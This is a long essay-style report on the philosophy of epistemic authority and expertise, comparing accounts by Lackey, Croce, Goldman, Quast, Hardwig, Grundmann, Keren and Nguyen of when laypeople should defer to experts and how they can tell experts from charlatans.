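It sounds odd to say that a forensic scientist is only advising a juror who knows nothing about gunshot residue, since he seems to have nothing to weigh. Lackey answers that the juror can still have evidence about how reliable the scientist is, and may give the scientist's word so much weight that he is almost certain to believe it. She compares experts to personal trainers, who sometimes watch a client exercise and sometimes almost do the exercise for him.

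In such cases the juror will believe the same thing whether he weighs or preempts. The difference matters when someone has reasons of his own, like the child who saw the goldfish. If the child treats his grandmother as an adviser, he can give up his theory because her explanation is much better and still ask her why the fish were gulping. Lackey's earlier paper *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) rejects any policy of always adding or always replacing reasons, even one limited to cases of agreement or of disagreement. The goldfish example supports her on this point against Croce.

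Lackey's model is less convincing as a way to choose between experts. She says that even when people cannot tell which of two experts is more reliable, they can tell which one explains more clearly and listens better. This will help them find the better explainer, but it helps them find the truth only if people who explain well also tend to be right. A skilled charlatan can also be patient, clear and attentive.

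### Authorities on how to form beliefs

Popowicz wants to keep preemption but apply it to methods. He bases authority on skill in an *epistemic practice*, the shared methods that people in a field use to answer its questions. An authority has the skills and evidence that the practice requires, and the person who relies on her has much less skill or none. That person recognises that the practice answers questions he cares about and that she is good at it, so he sees her as a source of something he wants. She can also give him preemptive reasons about how to conduct the inquiry.

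Popowicz (2021), in *Doctor Knows Best*, describes visiting a dermatologist about scaly patches that were spreading over his arms. He suspected that he was allergic to his new foam mattress. "Forget about the mattress," the doctor told him, and he did. On Popowicz's view, the doctor has authority over what counts as a good reason, and only indirectly over what the patient believes. The patient can still use his other reasons, with the doctor's guidance about how much weight to give them.

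This resembles what a Socratic authority does, since both help people with the weight of their reasons. But the dermatologist did not explain why the mattress didn't matter, so the patient learned the weight of one reason but not how to judge a similar one. He would have to ask again about a new pillow. Preemption about methods gives people more beliefs to take on trust, and they can also hold these beliefs about reasons without understanding them.

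Popowicz has a better case when people want to learn the practice itself. Someone learning to ride a bicycle moves her foot when her teacher tells her to, even if she is inclined to do something else. He thinks people learn to reason scientifically or philosophically in a similar way. They need to imitate and practise as well as learn rules, and at first they may have to follow an instruction before they see its point. A chemistry student who keeps a careful record of a failed experiment because her supervisor insists on it may not understand why until she needs the record. She gains a skill, which Croce's two kinds of authority do not obviously cover.

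People can also want different things from those who know better. In *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, Popowicz imagines asking the physicist Peter Higgs about subatomic particles without being able to follow the mathematics. He would be looking for a few true beliefs, and nothing he had observed about everyday objects would help Higgs. But a patient knows things about his symptoms that his doctor does not, and what the patient should do may also depend on whether he would accept a shorter life in return for a better one. Popowicz offers his account as a further kind of authority for readers who, like Croce, prefer to recognise several.

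Moving preemption to methods does not settle what to do when authorities disagree. If one dermatologist asks about mattresses and another thinks they are irrelevant, Popowicz says that something may be wrong with the practice, the two may be following different practices, or one of them may not be much of an authority. He admits that an outsider has no straightforward way to tell which it is.

Popowicz also thinks that Croce counts the wrong people as authorities. If Popowicz emails his supervisor in Cologne to ask about the weather there and is told that it is cold, the supervisor seems to qualify as an authority of belief on Croce's account. Popowicz thinks this is nothing like consulting a meteorologist. The cases do differ, but that need not count against Croce. The supervisor is much better placed than Popowicz to know whether it is cold in Cologne that day, and the meteorologist is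 an authority on much more.

His objection to Croce's emphasis on relationships is stronger. Croce thinks an authority can be sensitive to someone's needs only if she has a relationship with him. But people learn string theory from authors who have never heard of them. Popowicz also imagines a mathematician who mutters to himself as he works, criticising some methods and approving of others, unaware that anyone is watching. The mathematician is not trying to help anyone, so he lacks what makes the grandmother a good authority. But observers who already know enough mathematics to use the same methods could learn a great deal by listening to him and correcting their own work.

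## Do experts exist to serve laypeople or to advance research?

The muttering mathematician is an expert because of his standing in mathematics, whether or not anyone is listening. On Croce's account, though, he is not an authority for the people watching him, because being an authority depends on one's relation to a particular person.

In Jäger and Malfatti's example, an elementary school teacher is an authority for a child who needs help with a sum, without being an expert mathematician. Conversely, two equally good leading algebraists are both experts, but neither is an authority for the other. There may even be authorities on subjects that have no experts. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Alison Hills have argued that nobody is an expert on morality, yet people with a hard decision to make still consult someone whose moral judgment they admire.

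*Objective Expertise and Functionalist Constraints* (Croce 2019) describes a physicist called Ivory Tower, an expert who helps nobody understand anything. He is developing cameras that see through walls and around corners, so that rescuers can find people in dangerous terrain and cars can avoid accidents. He refuses to discuss it with outsiders and deals with other people only as much as he must to keep his job. In Jäger's terms, he is an actual authority for laypeople but not a recognised one.

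A teacher who has never added anything to mathematics is no less of an authority for a child. Whether experts have to add something to their field depends on what experts are for.

### Two definitions of an expert

In *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, Croce compares two definitions of an expert. Both start from the job experts do and then specify what a person needs in order to do it, a method Croce takes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman.

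According to the *service definition*, which Croce finds in Goldman's recent work and in David Coady's, experts exist to help laypeople. Someone is an expert in a domain if and only if she has the capacity to help others, especially laypeople, solve problems or carry out tasks in that domain that they could not manage alone. She can help them by passing on her distinctive knowledge or skills.

According to the *research definition*, someone is an expert in a domain if and only if she has the capacity to contribute to its "epistemic progress", which she can do by offering true answers to the questions under dispute. Croce bases this on an older paper by Goldman, which described experts as able to generate new knowledge.

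A family doctor who explains things well but has no gift for research counts as an expert only under the service definition, while Ivory Tower counts as one only under the research definition, which Croce defends.

### Why true beliefs are not enough

Goldman requires an expert to have more true beliefs about the domain, and fewer false ones, than most people have. Croce drops the requirement about false beliefs. Patients with questions about an experimental cancer drug should ask the oncologists who are testing it, even though the oncologists may have several false beliefs about it and a herbalist who suspends judgment on everything to do with the drug has none.

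Goldman also thinks that an expert needs a substantial number of true beliefs in absolute terms. Coady disagrees, and Croce thinks Coady is right *if* the job of experts is to help laypeople. Croce imagines Emma, who belongs to a closed community led by a faith healer and has read an introductory medical textbook. She can correct her neighbours' beliefs about medicine, so the service definition counts her as an expert in medicine, which looks like a reason to reject the definition.

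Croce's main example against Goldman is Denny, a ski instructor with an extraordinary memory. His brother Brett has to take a physiology exam of 100 multiple-choice questions, which a computer picks from a list of 10,000. Denny memorises the whole list with the correct answers. During the exam, Brett sends him screenshots and Denny sends back the answers, including five deliberate mistakes to avoid suspicion. Brett passes with distinction.

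Denny has more true beliefs about physiology than most people and has helped a layperson solve a problem, but he is not an expert, because he lacks understanding. He may have memorised that a resting body needs about five litres of blood a minute, and that training makes the heart pump more blood with each beat, without being able to work out why athletes have slow pulses. Croce does not think the problem is that Denny's beliefs lack support. Denny learned them from a reliable source, so many philosophers would say that he knows them.

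Croce therefore replaces "more true beliefs" with "better understanding", meaning that an expert's understanding of the domain is broader, deeper and more significant than most people's.

Grundmann's *Experts* gives a case that avoids the possible objection that Denny's list was too short. Max cannot do advanced mathematics, but his friend Andrew, a world-famous mathematician, instantly answers whatever Max asks. Max can therefore get a true belief about almost any mathematical question, including new ones, but he is still not an expert.

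Grundmann thinks someone can be an expert without understanding. His example is the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who found correct solutions to many difficult problems without having proofs of them and, Grundmann thinks, without understanding why they were correct. Grundmann defines an expert as someone who has more evidence than most people, reasons better from it, and is sufficiently competent as a result.

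The example of Ramanujan is not decisive. A proof is one way to see how mathematical facts are connected, but he could hardly have found so many correct formulas without seeing some connections. If he saw none, it is hard to say what evidence he was reasoning from, so he would not clearly fit Grundmann's definition either.

### Loren, Yaos and Shyler

Croce thinks the service definition includes non-experts even when understanding is added to it. One is Loren, his name for the grandmother who explained to her grandson how fish breathe. Another is his friend Yaos, who has just finished an introductory Portuguese course and teaches him what she learned. Both can help a beginner, but Loren isn't a zoologist and Yaos isn't an expert in Portuguese.

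Croce says that neither of them is better placed in her subject than most people. This is doubtful for Yaos. Fewer than one person in twenty speaks any Portuguese, so after one course she probably understands the language better than most people in the world do. She fails to count as an expert only if "most people" means most people who have studied the subject, or if an expert must also reach some minimum standard.

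Goldman also has a reply to both examples. His definition includes "a variety of problems" and "distinctive" knowledge, and someone who can teach one friend to order coffee in Lisbon hardly meets that description. If an expert must be able to help most people with a wide range of problems, then Loren and Yaos do not qualify.

Shyler is a harder case for him. She is a chemist who has made and published discoveries, but she works alone as much as she can and has no novice-oriented abilities, the skills of responding to what a learner needs. She is obviously an expert, but rewording "a variety of problems" would not make her able to help laypeople.

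A defender of the service definition could say that Shyler helps laypeople indirectly, as Marie Curie did, because her discoveries will one day allow somebody to answer their questions. Croce answers that if indirect help is enough, it is no longer clear what capacity Shyler and Yaos are supposed to share. He seems right, because anyone who does useful work in a field eventually helps laypeople.

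### What advancing a field takes

Understanding a field better than most people is not enough to advance it. Croce adapts an example of Coady's in which a distinguished scholar has a car accident. Her memory is intact and she still understands her field, but she cannot contribute to it because she can no longer do research or take in new information.

Some people can understand a field but lack the character to add to it. Croce therefore says that an expert also needs *research-oriented abilities*, the virtues that allow someone to use her understanding to find and tackle new problems. His examples include curiosity, creativity, thoroughness, perseverance, courage and open-mindedness. A chemist without curiosity may never ask a good question, and one without thoroughness may throw away an odd reading that would have led to a discovery. Coady thinks such virtues are only evidence of expertise,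 not part of it.

The injured scholar is an awkward example for Croce because, on the research definition, she stops being an expert on the day of the accident. Yet a student could learn from her for years, until her knowledge became outdated, and would naturally call her an expert during that time.

Grundmann offers further counterexamples. After a stroke, someone may be unable to speak or write but still think about her subject as clearly as before. A logician may write all his proofs in a private notation that nobody else can read. An expert on the origin and quality of wines has no science to advance. But mathematicians have helped biology make enormous progress without being experts in biology.

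Croce can answer the last example, because he also requires an expert to understand the field she contributes to. He could say that the stroke patient still has her capacity but cannot use it, like a pianist with a broken wrist. The wine expert is a harder case for him, because her expertise seems to involve only being good at answering questions about particular bottles.

### Are true answers the right measure of progress?

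Many mathematicians would object that the research definition mentions only "true answers". On 11 September 2026, Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, himself included. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but say that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution was a sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that mass-producing "true/false" statements could do more harm than good. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, replies that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while others mainly want understanding and value solving problems as a means to it. He does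 not want to call either attitude wrong. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind adds that mathematical truths can be worth having even if nobody understands them. If Nguyen is right, true answers are one form of progress, but neither he nor Gowers thinks they are the only form. Croce's definition should therefore also count better understanding of a field as progress, which would fit his view that an expert needs understanding and not just true beliefs.

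If better understanding counts as progress in research, serving laypeople and advancing research are harder to separate. Suppose someone finds a three-page proof of a theorem that used to take eighty pages. She has not answered an open question, but specialists now understand the theorem better, and so can graduate students who could never have read the old proof. The same proof has advanced the field and helped learners.

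### Must an expert be able to explain herself?

Christian Quast thinks the two jobs should not be separated. In *Expertise* (Quast 2016), he argues that the word essentially refers to a kind of service relation. In *Towards a Balanced Account of Expertise* (Quast 2018), he adds that being an expert involves both having certain abilities and playing a certain role for other people, and that neither can be reduced to the other.

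His example of someone who fills the role without having the abilities is Kobe, who has an excellent reputation for translating Swahili into English. Kobe secretly sends all the work to freelancers and sells their translations as his own. He reliably delivers what his clients want, but he is not an expert translator.

Quast also describes a wine consultant who can correctly estimate the value of a cellar. A client finds her figure surprising and asks for her reasons, but she cannot or will not give any. Quast thinks this defeats her claim to be an expert. On his "balanced" account, an expert must be able to do the job, be able to explain it to her clients, and have a character that makes her willing to do both when appropriate.

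Croce objects that this is too demanding. Ivory Tower is an expert in optics even though he refuses to explain anything. A civil engineer may know how to demolish a bridge safely and be able to discuss it with other engineers, but be hopeless at explaining it to people who live nearby. Great athletes often can't say how they do what they do, and many would make poor coaches.

Croce also thinks that Quast makes expertise depend too much on who the clients are. Quast is willing to call his father-in-law an expert because he can fix a leaky drainpipe for Quast and his wife, who know nothing about such things. Croce replies that his aunt Renata would then be an expert too, since she helps people in a Ligurian village like and comment on Facebook posts, though she can do little else with social networks.

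The wine consultant example seems to show something about trust, since her client has good reason to hesitate if she will not explain a surprising figure. But if he then sells the cellar for the sum she named, and the same happens with her next twenty clients, it would be strange to deny that she is an expert, even though her silence made it hard for the first client to tell.

### Is this a dispute about a word?

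At the end of his reply to Quast, Croce distinguishes two kinds of expertise. People with *domain-oriented* expertise provide the services of a field. They include practitioners, such as plumbers and doctors, and innovators, who design better drainpipes or develop new cancer therapies. People with *novice-oriented* expertise, such as teachers and science popularisers, help laypeople understand what domain-oriented experts do.

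This is sensible, and it accounts for the wine expert, who is a practitioner. But it gives up much of what Croce had argued for. A plumber can now be an expert without advancing plumbing, and a good teacher can be an expert because she teaches well. Croce's disagreement with Goldman now seems to be only about who should be called an "expert".

Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce take a similar view of morality in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*. They argue that people who reason well about ethics and people who reliably act well are both moral experts, of different kinds. They cite a survey of more than four thousand philosophers, most of whom believe in moral expertise but disagree about what a moral expert is. If there are several kinds, some of this disagreement may arise because the philosophers had different kinds in mind.

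We can check whether a dispute is verbal by dropping the disputed word and seeing what disagreement remains. Without the word "expert", Goldman and Croce could agree about what everyone can do, including that Shyler can do research but cannot teach laypeople, and that Yaos can teach a beginner but cannot do research. They would still start from different questions, which can have different answers. Goldman wants to explain expertise by what experts can do for laypersons, while Croce asks what they do for a whole community, including other researchers.

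So the dispute over the definition is largely verbal. Croce's cases still show that a person may be able to advance a subject without being able to explain it, or the reverse.

Who counts as an expert also matters in practice, because courts, newspapers and ministries listen to people they regard as experts. Croce argues that a community needs objective criteria for expertise so that laypeople can tell experts from charlatans. That is a good reason to have criteria, but not to use the same ones everywhere. A patient who wants to know whether two medicines are safe together should ask a pharmacist rather than a research chemist, even if the chemist has discovered more molecules.

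### Groups that provide both services

A research institute can both serve laypeople and advance research even if nobody who works there is good at both. In *For a Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, Croce extends the research definition of an expert to groups. A group is a collective expert in a domain if and only if it has more true beliefs about the domain than most agents do and has research-oriented abilities.

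Croce thinks a group can know something that no individual member knows. In his example, a team of engineers is testing a new material for drones. Each engineer does one part of the test and enters the results into a computer, which combines them and reliably predicts that the material is resilient enough. In his view, the team knows this even though no single engineer does yet.

For the abilities, Croce relies on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's account of group virtues. A team of biologists is open-minded if its members jointly commit to open-mindedness and the team reliably takes opposing evidence seriously, even if some of them are dogmatic in their private lives. Members can also divide the work that a virtue requires. Croce imagines the biologists taking a public stand against anti-vaccine campaigners. Some write a statement explaining the value of their research to a wide audience,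 others work out how to respond to political attacks, and others seek support from the institution's administrators.

Croce suggests that policy makers can use his distinction to decide whether to support groups that innovate or groups that help laypeople. His example of the biologists shows that one group can do some of each. Ivory Tower could stay in his laboratory while a colleague answered the public's questions about his cameras. Even Kobe's business looks better when judged as a group, since he and his freelancers together are good at translating Swahili, though Kobe alone is not.

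But Croce returns to true beliefs when he defines a collective expert. He sets understanding aside because it is complicated to extend to groups. This omission matters if the group is supposed to explain anything. The drone team has the right answer about the material, but perhaps nobody on the team can say why it is strong enough. In that respect, the team is like Denny. Its members can divide up the facts, but someone has to see how the facts fit together to explain them to an outsider.

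A press officer who had memorised a summary of Shyler's latest paper would be no better off. The institute needs someone who can follow Shyler's work and explain it in a way laypeople can follow. This person doesn't have to be able to make Shyler's discoveries, so a fairly ordinary chemist who teaches well might be ideal.

### Should experts who teach badly stick to research?

Croce concludes that experts who can't teach do more for society by advancing their fields than by working as epistemic authorities or trying to become them. He says researchers would ideally teach everyone, because they have up-to-date knowledge and can direct learners to the questions worth exploring. But great researchers may teach less effectively than trained teachers who do no research.

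The argument depends on whether someone else can take over Shyler's teaching. Suppose she makes two discoveries a year if she only does research. If she spends half her time teaching, she makes one discovery and helps ten students understand chemistry. A trained teacher in her place would make no discoveries but would help fifty students understand it. If her university can hire that teacher, moving Shyler to full-time research adds one discovery and forty students who understand chemistry. If it can't, the university has to choose between a second discovery and ten students' understanding, and Croce does not say which is worth more.

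His conclusion is therefore most convincing for introductory courses, which many people can teach, and least convincing for a new result that only a handful of specialists understand. If those specialists all stay in their laboratories, nobody else can explain the result or train their successors.

Avoiding laypeople may also be bad for research. Jäger and Malfatti point out that a layperson's questions can lead an authority to reconsider something she took for granted, or to find support for a claim she had thought self-evident. They add that laypeople cannot help authorities as systematically or reliably as authorities can help them, so this benefit is a reason for Shyler to take questions occasionally rather than to teach every week.

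Croce also gives no evidence about how long it takes a poor teacher to improve. He would probably be right that Shyler should spend her time on chemistry if she needed five years of training, but a two-week course that helped her for the rest of her career would be worth taking.

His argument also doesn't excuse Ivory Tower, since Croce describes him as unwilling, rather than unable, to explain his work. If he could explain his cameras to a rescue team in an afternoon, he would lose very little research time.

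## When is it good enough to believe without understanding?

A rescue team can use one of Ivory Tower's cameras without knowing any optics. If he tells them that a certain blur on the screen is a person behind a wall, they only have to believe him and start digging. Most of us rely on specialists in this way every day, and some philosophers think we are usually right not to ask for an explanation.

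### Hardwig's case for dependence

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) listed things he believed without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

Hardwig thought it could be rational to believe an expert without understanding her evidence. A layperson needs good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons for her view, and he can have them even if he could never do her research or follow or judge her evidence. Hardwig had struggled with first-year calculus and suspected that he would never be able to follow the case for relativity. If that made his belief in relativity irrational, then most beliefs in any complex society would be too, and people would become less rational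 as their society learned more.

Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for yourself. A patient should not diagnose himself, even after reading up on his symptoms. He can raise objections, but only people with medical training can judge them, so he may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems good to him. Hardwig allowed exceptions when there is reason to think an expert is biased, lying or protecting colleagues. If the experts disagree, the patient should suspend judgment when he can.

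This is less dismissive of laypeople's reasons than it sounds. The child who saw goldfish gulping at the surface could tell his grandmother about it and let her decide what it shows, so his observation would not be wasted. But this works only if the authority listens, and Bocheński's flight instructor had no time to listen because he was already climbing into his plane.

Researchers depend on one another too. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then measured 300,000 events to find the 47 it was looking for. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. According to Hardwig, either a person can know something without having the evidence for it or fully understanding it, or only the group knows it.

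The example shows that nobody can avoid depending on others, but these physicists understood more than laypeople usually do. Each knew part of the experiment and roughly how the other parts fitted in, and the team met to argue about how to analyse the data. A patient who takes a pill because his doctor recommends it usually can't join an argument like that.

### When there is nothing to give up

Jäger's concession about people who are completely clueless fits with his objections to preemption, because they are about giving up *good* reasons. Suppose a tourist who knows nothing about mushrooms asks a mycologist whether the white one in her basket is safe. She has no good reasons of her own to give up, so she loses nothing by letting the mycologist's answer settle the matter.

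The tourist still needs to know that the mycologist is reliable, and Jäger notes that people choose their authorities more carefully when their lives depend on the answer. She should therefore check that the person advising her is a mycologist and not just someone who sounds confident.

Few people are completely clueless about the things that matter to them. A patient has usually noticed something about his symptoms and has often read about them. The harder question is whether he should also defer when he has reasons of his own.

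### Does thinking for yourself make you less accurate?

In *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, Grundmann rejects the Enlightenment principle that you must always use your own reasons. He argues that following it makes laypeople less accurate and helps conspiracy theories spread.

Grundmann imagines Bryan, who is brilliant at mental arithmetic and takes a few seconds to add 175,998 and 22,453. Grundmann says that doing the sum yourself gives you nothing to use. If you get Bryan's answer, your calculation makes no difference, and if you get another answer, you have probably made a mistake. He is convincing about different answers, but he overlooks how a matching answer should affect your confidence. Two people who work separately seldom make the same mistake in a six-digit sum, so a match is a good reason to be surer that Bryan is right.

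Lackey had suggested that laypeople could keep considering their own reasons but give the authority's word enough weight to outweigh them every time. Grundmann replies that the weight has to match how trustworthy the authority is. Suppose an authority's credence in some claim is 0.55, a layperson's is 0.1, and he regards her as twice as trustworthy as himself. His weighted average is (2 × 0.55 + 0.1) ÷ 3, or 0.4, so he still thinks the claim is probably false even though the authority thinks it is probably true.

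This shows that weighing and deferring can lead to different conclusions. But he loses little in this case, since the authority herself thinks there is a 45 percent chance that the claim is false. Averaging is also only one way to weigh opinions.

Lackey's other suggestion was to follow the authority except when you are certain that she is wrong. Grundmann draws on the psychologist David Dunning to argue that laypeople's certainty is a poor guide. People feel confident when they can give reasons for a judgment, when it comes easily, and when it fits what they already believe. All three can be true of someone who knows very little about the subject.

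One of Grundmann's examples is the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and lets her switch to the third. She should switch, because her first choice is right one time in three, and the other two times the car is behind the third door. Yet in the studies Grundmann cites, an average of 85 percent of people don't switch, because the two unopened doors seem equally good.

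His other example is the collapse of the World Trade Center. The towers took between 14 and 16 seconds to fall, and an object dropped from the top would have taken about nine. Experts' simulations showed that this was to be expected, but to some people it seemed impossible without explosives.

Both examples show that an expert judgment can seem absurd and still be true. They don't show how often this happens, because Grundmann picked cases in which the experts were right. He accepts that whether Lackey's rule would help people is an empirical question. But other philosophers support his general point. Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, says that thinking a question through alone is typically not the best available way to answer it, and Moldovan (2025), in *The limits of autonomous critical thinking*, lists several philosophers who concluded that non-experts are unreliable at assessing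 technical evidence without relying on experts.

### When does overriding an authority pay?

The track-record argument for deference leaves room for exceptions, if people make them on the right questions. In this report's own example, an authority is right on 90 questions out of 100 and a layperson on 60. The layperson accepts the authority's answers on 90 of the questions and goes by his own on the other ten.

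| What the layperson does | Right answers from her | Right answers from him | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows her | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Overrides her on ten questions chosen at random | 81 | 6 | 87 |
| Overrides her on the ten questions where she is right only half the time | 85 | 6 | 91 |

If he overrides her at random, he loses nine right answers and gains six. In the last row he loses five and gains six, so he does slightly better than if he had always followed her. Partial understanding therefore improves his accuracy only if it helps him identify the cases where she is less reliable.

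He has to be good at picking out her weak cases. Suppose ten of the 100 questions are weak cases for her. If he overrides her on seven of these and on three ordinary questions by mistake, he still does slightly worse than if he had always followed her. To avoid this, at least eight of his ten overrides must be on weak cases. The example also assumes that he is as good at her weak cases as at the other questions. If he can only guess at them, he gains nothing even when he picks them perfectly.

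He would usually do better to use his understanding to decide when to ask someone else. If a second specialist is right on eight of the ten hard questions, consulting her on all ten brings his total to 93.

Laypeople can sometimes recognise a weak case without knowing the subject. Grundmann says they may use what he calls domain-independent reasons, such as signs that an expert is biased, drunk or tired, has made a logical mistake, or is at odds with her colleagues. His example is Peter Duesberg, a distinguished molecular biologist who denied that a virus causes AIDS. Duesberg influenced the South African government, which failed to provide antiretroviral drugs, and hundreds of thousands of people died who could have lived. A layperson could not have judged the virology, but it was public knowledge that Duesberg had published his arguments in leading journals and that his colleagues had rejected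 them.

This check fails when the whole field is corrupt, as Soviet biology was when the state backed Trofim Lysenko's rejection of genetics. Grundmann concedes this, but doubts that many laypeople would have seen through Lysenko by their own reasoning either. In his book *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (2026), he defends preemption and tries to show how much independent thinking it allows.

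### What the mere believer lacks

Grundmann himself names two drawbacks of deference. People who only defer never come to understand anything, and if nobody practised reasoning, a society would eventually run out of experts.

His solution is to separate what people believe from what they practise. He describes an amateur mathematician who accepts a theorem because an expert does, and then tries to prove it himself "off-line", without basing his belief on his attempts. If he often reaches the results he already accepts, he is making progress. Everett (2015), in *Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief*, similarly distinguishes two senses of rational belief. In one sense, it is rational to believe whatever is most probably true, given everything you have heard from others. In the other, it is rational to go only by the evidence and arguments, even if this makes you less likely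 to be right.

Off-line practice suits someone with spare time and a list of answers to check against, but most people who defer have neither. They miss the reasons behind what they believe. For example, a pharmacist tells a man who takes simvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, not to eat grapefruit. He believes her but doesn't know her reason, which is that grapefruit blocks an enzyme in the gut that breaks the drug down, so too much of the drug would reach his blood.

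He will have trouble applying her advice to new cases. Seville oranges, which people use for marmalade, can have the same effect as grapefruit. The pharmacist could easily tell him this if he asked, but it may never occur to him to ask about marmalade. Someone who knew that a substance in grapefruit was to blame might at least wonder about related fruits.

He may also fail to notice when his belief has lost its support. Suppose his doctor moves him to pravastatin, which does not depend on that enzyme. He no longer has any reason to avoid grapefruit, but he keeps avoiding it. People who defer face this risk because, as Keren explains in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, an authority's word passes on her own good reasons. If she has none, she gives others only a misleading reason. If researchers withdrew the studies behind a piece of advice, a layperson's belief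 would likewise lose its support without any change that he could see. A pharmacist who reviews his prescriptions can warn him of such a change, which he would miss if he relied on a leaflet that he read once.

*Explaining the belief to others* is a problem if they don't share his trust in pharmacists. When his sister asks what is wrong with grapefruit, he can refer her to the pharmacist. That is a good answer if she trusts pharmacists, but otherwise he has nothing else to offer, and the pharmacist would have to talk to her directly.

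Finally, he may lack a decision that is *his own*. He can make one without working everything out for himself. *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy* treats it as a misconception that autonomy in thinking means intellectual independence, and cites Hardwig as someone who conflated the two. The man can take the pharmacist's word about the risk and still decide for himself what to do about it. But if he only has the rule "no grapefruit", he doesn't know there is anything to decide. Someone who eats grapefruit every morning might prefer to ask for a different drug. The pharmacist can tell him about his options, but the choice also depends on how much he likes grapefruit, which only he knows.

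Staying in touch with an authority can therefore make up for much of what he lacks, particularly if she contacts him when something changes, without waiting for him to ask. He still has to know what to ask and make his own choices. How much a person needs to understand depends partly on how easily they can reach someone who does. A sailor about to spend six months alone at sea has more reason to learn how her medicines work than someone who lives near a pharmacy.

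### Understanding who knows what

In *The Public Understanding of What?*, Arnon Keren (2018) argues that science education should make laypeople "competent outsiders", a phrase he takes from the education researcher Noah Feinstein, rather than try to bring their understanding closer to that of scientists. His proposal falls between plain deference and learning the subject.

A competent outsider in a debate about a nuclear power station, for example, could not calculate how a reactor behaves. But she might know that a nuclear engineer can say how likely a leak is and that an epidemiologist can say how one would affect people nearby. She might also know that neither has special authority on whether the electricity is worth the risk.

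This is still a kind of understanding, but of how research works rather than of reactors. With it, the man who takes simvastatin would know to ask a pharmacist about food and drugs, and would know that a new prescription is a good time to do so, but he still could not explain to his sister what grapefruit does.

Some evidence suggests that people can manage the first step. *Knowing Who Knows* (2016) asked university students to judge how relevant experts from different disciplines were to scientific topics the students knew little about. WAMC's *We may not need an electorate of scientists* (2016) reported that adults are quite good at matching topics to the right kinds of experts. But this skill does not help much when two experts in the same field, such as epidemiology, disagree.

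Even finding a real expert may not be enough. Keren's *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) argues that expertise covers a broad field, while authority on a particular question depends on how well-founded someone's belief about that question is. For example, when the columnist Marilyn vos Savant gave the correct answer to the Monty Hall problem in a magazine in 1990, many readers with doctorates, some of them mathematicians, wrote in to tell her she was wrong. The mathematicians were experts in their field, but they had no authority on this question because they had not thought it through. Anyone who went by their qualifications would have accepted the wrong answer.

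Watson (2025) argues in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts. If so, Keren's competent outsider does best where the experts mostly agree, and her main task is to find out whether they do. When they are divided, she may not know what to believe even if she can identify the experts.

### Can laypeople tell a good explainer from a charlatan?

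In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives laypeople a reason to be wary of choosing between two experts by asking both to explain themselves. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need a way to tell when they have thought about a subject enough. Nguyen suggests that they often treat confusion as a sign to continue and a feeling of clarity as a sign to stop. Someone who can produce that feeling artificially can therefore get people to stop before they find the flaws in what he tells them. Nguyen offers this as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing, but some related findings support it. For instance, people are more likely to believe a statement printed in a legible font.

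A manipulator who wants to fake understanding has to give people the sense of ease that comes with real understanding. A conspiracy theory can do this because, once its followers accept that a secret group controls the newspapers and universities, they can explain almost any event in a sentence. One believer in a flat Earth told CNN that life and the universe now felt "more manageable".

A manipulator also has an advantage over an honest expert, because he can choose the most satisfying story, while she has to include the exceptions and admit what she doesn't know. Lackey advised laypeople to look at who explains better when they can't tell which expert is more reliable. But if Nguyen is right, a very clear explanation could count against the person who gives it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 out of 100 people who offer to explain a subject are honest and ten are charlatans. If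 half of the honest people and nine of the charlatans are very clear, then nine of the 54 very clear explainers are charlatans. A listener who picks one of those 54 at random has a 17 percent chance of getting a charlatan, compared with 10 percent if he picks from all 100.

The figures would be different in a school, where most of what pupils hear is true and someone has checked the textbooks. Nguyen cites an analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who found that ease of thinking is a useful guide to truth when most of the statements people encounter are true. Clarity is a worse guide on subjects that attract people with something to sell.

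It also matters whether laypeople can detect an expert's mistakes. If an engineer has a bad theory of bridges, her bridges fall down, and anybody can see that. Nguyen contrasts this with morality and with complicated social and scientific questions, where a layperson may never find out that he was misled. A layperson can therefore test an explainer by asking for predictions he can check himself, since a charlatan will find it harder to predict events than to explain them afterward.

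Where no such test is available, laypeople have to rely on what other experts think of the explainer. Hardwig thought that he could catch only the more obvious quacks by asking the right questions, and that checking one expert meant relying on others. But some charlatans prepare their followers to dismiss other experts. Nguyen describes echo chambers, communities that teach their members to distrust all outsiders. Members who already believe that scientists are corrupt will take scientists' criticism as a sign that their own side is right.

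In later work, Nguyen adds that beings with limited time have to take shortcuts and trust one another, so nobody can be completely safe from manipulation. A layperson can still notice, without knowing the subject, when an explainer's theory implies that every critic is dishonest, and be suspicious of that explainer. Such a theory does not prove that the explainer is a charlatan, because critics are sometimes dishonest. Tobacco companies, for example, paid scientists to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. But people who accused them could point to particular scientists and payments, and a layperson could follow that evidence without knowing any medicine.

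## What happens when experts explain their reasons to laypeople?

Nguyen suggests that people stop investigating once a subject feels clear to them. If so, an expert who explains herself well could leave laypeople too sure of their own judgment. Psychologists have tested this by giving people the same information in easy and difficult versions. Other studies have tested how much people learn from an explanation and found more encouraging results.

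### Easy articles and confident readers

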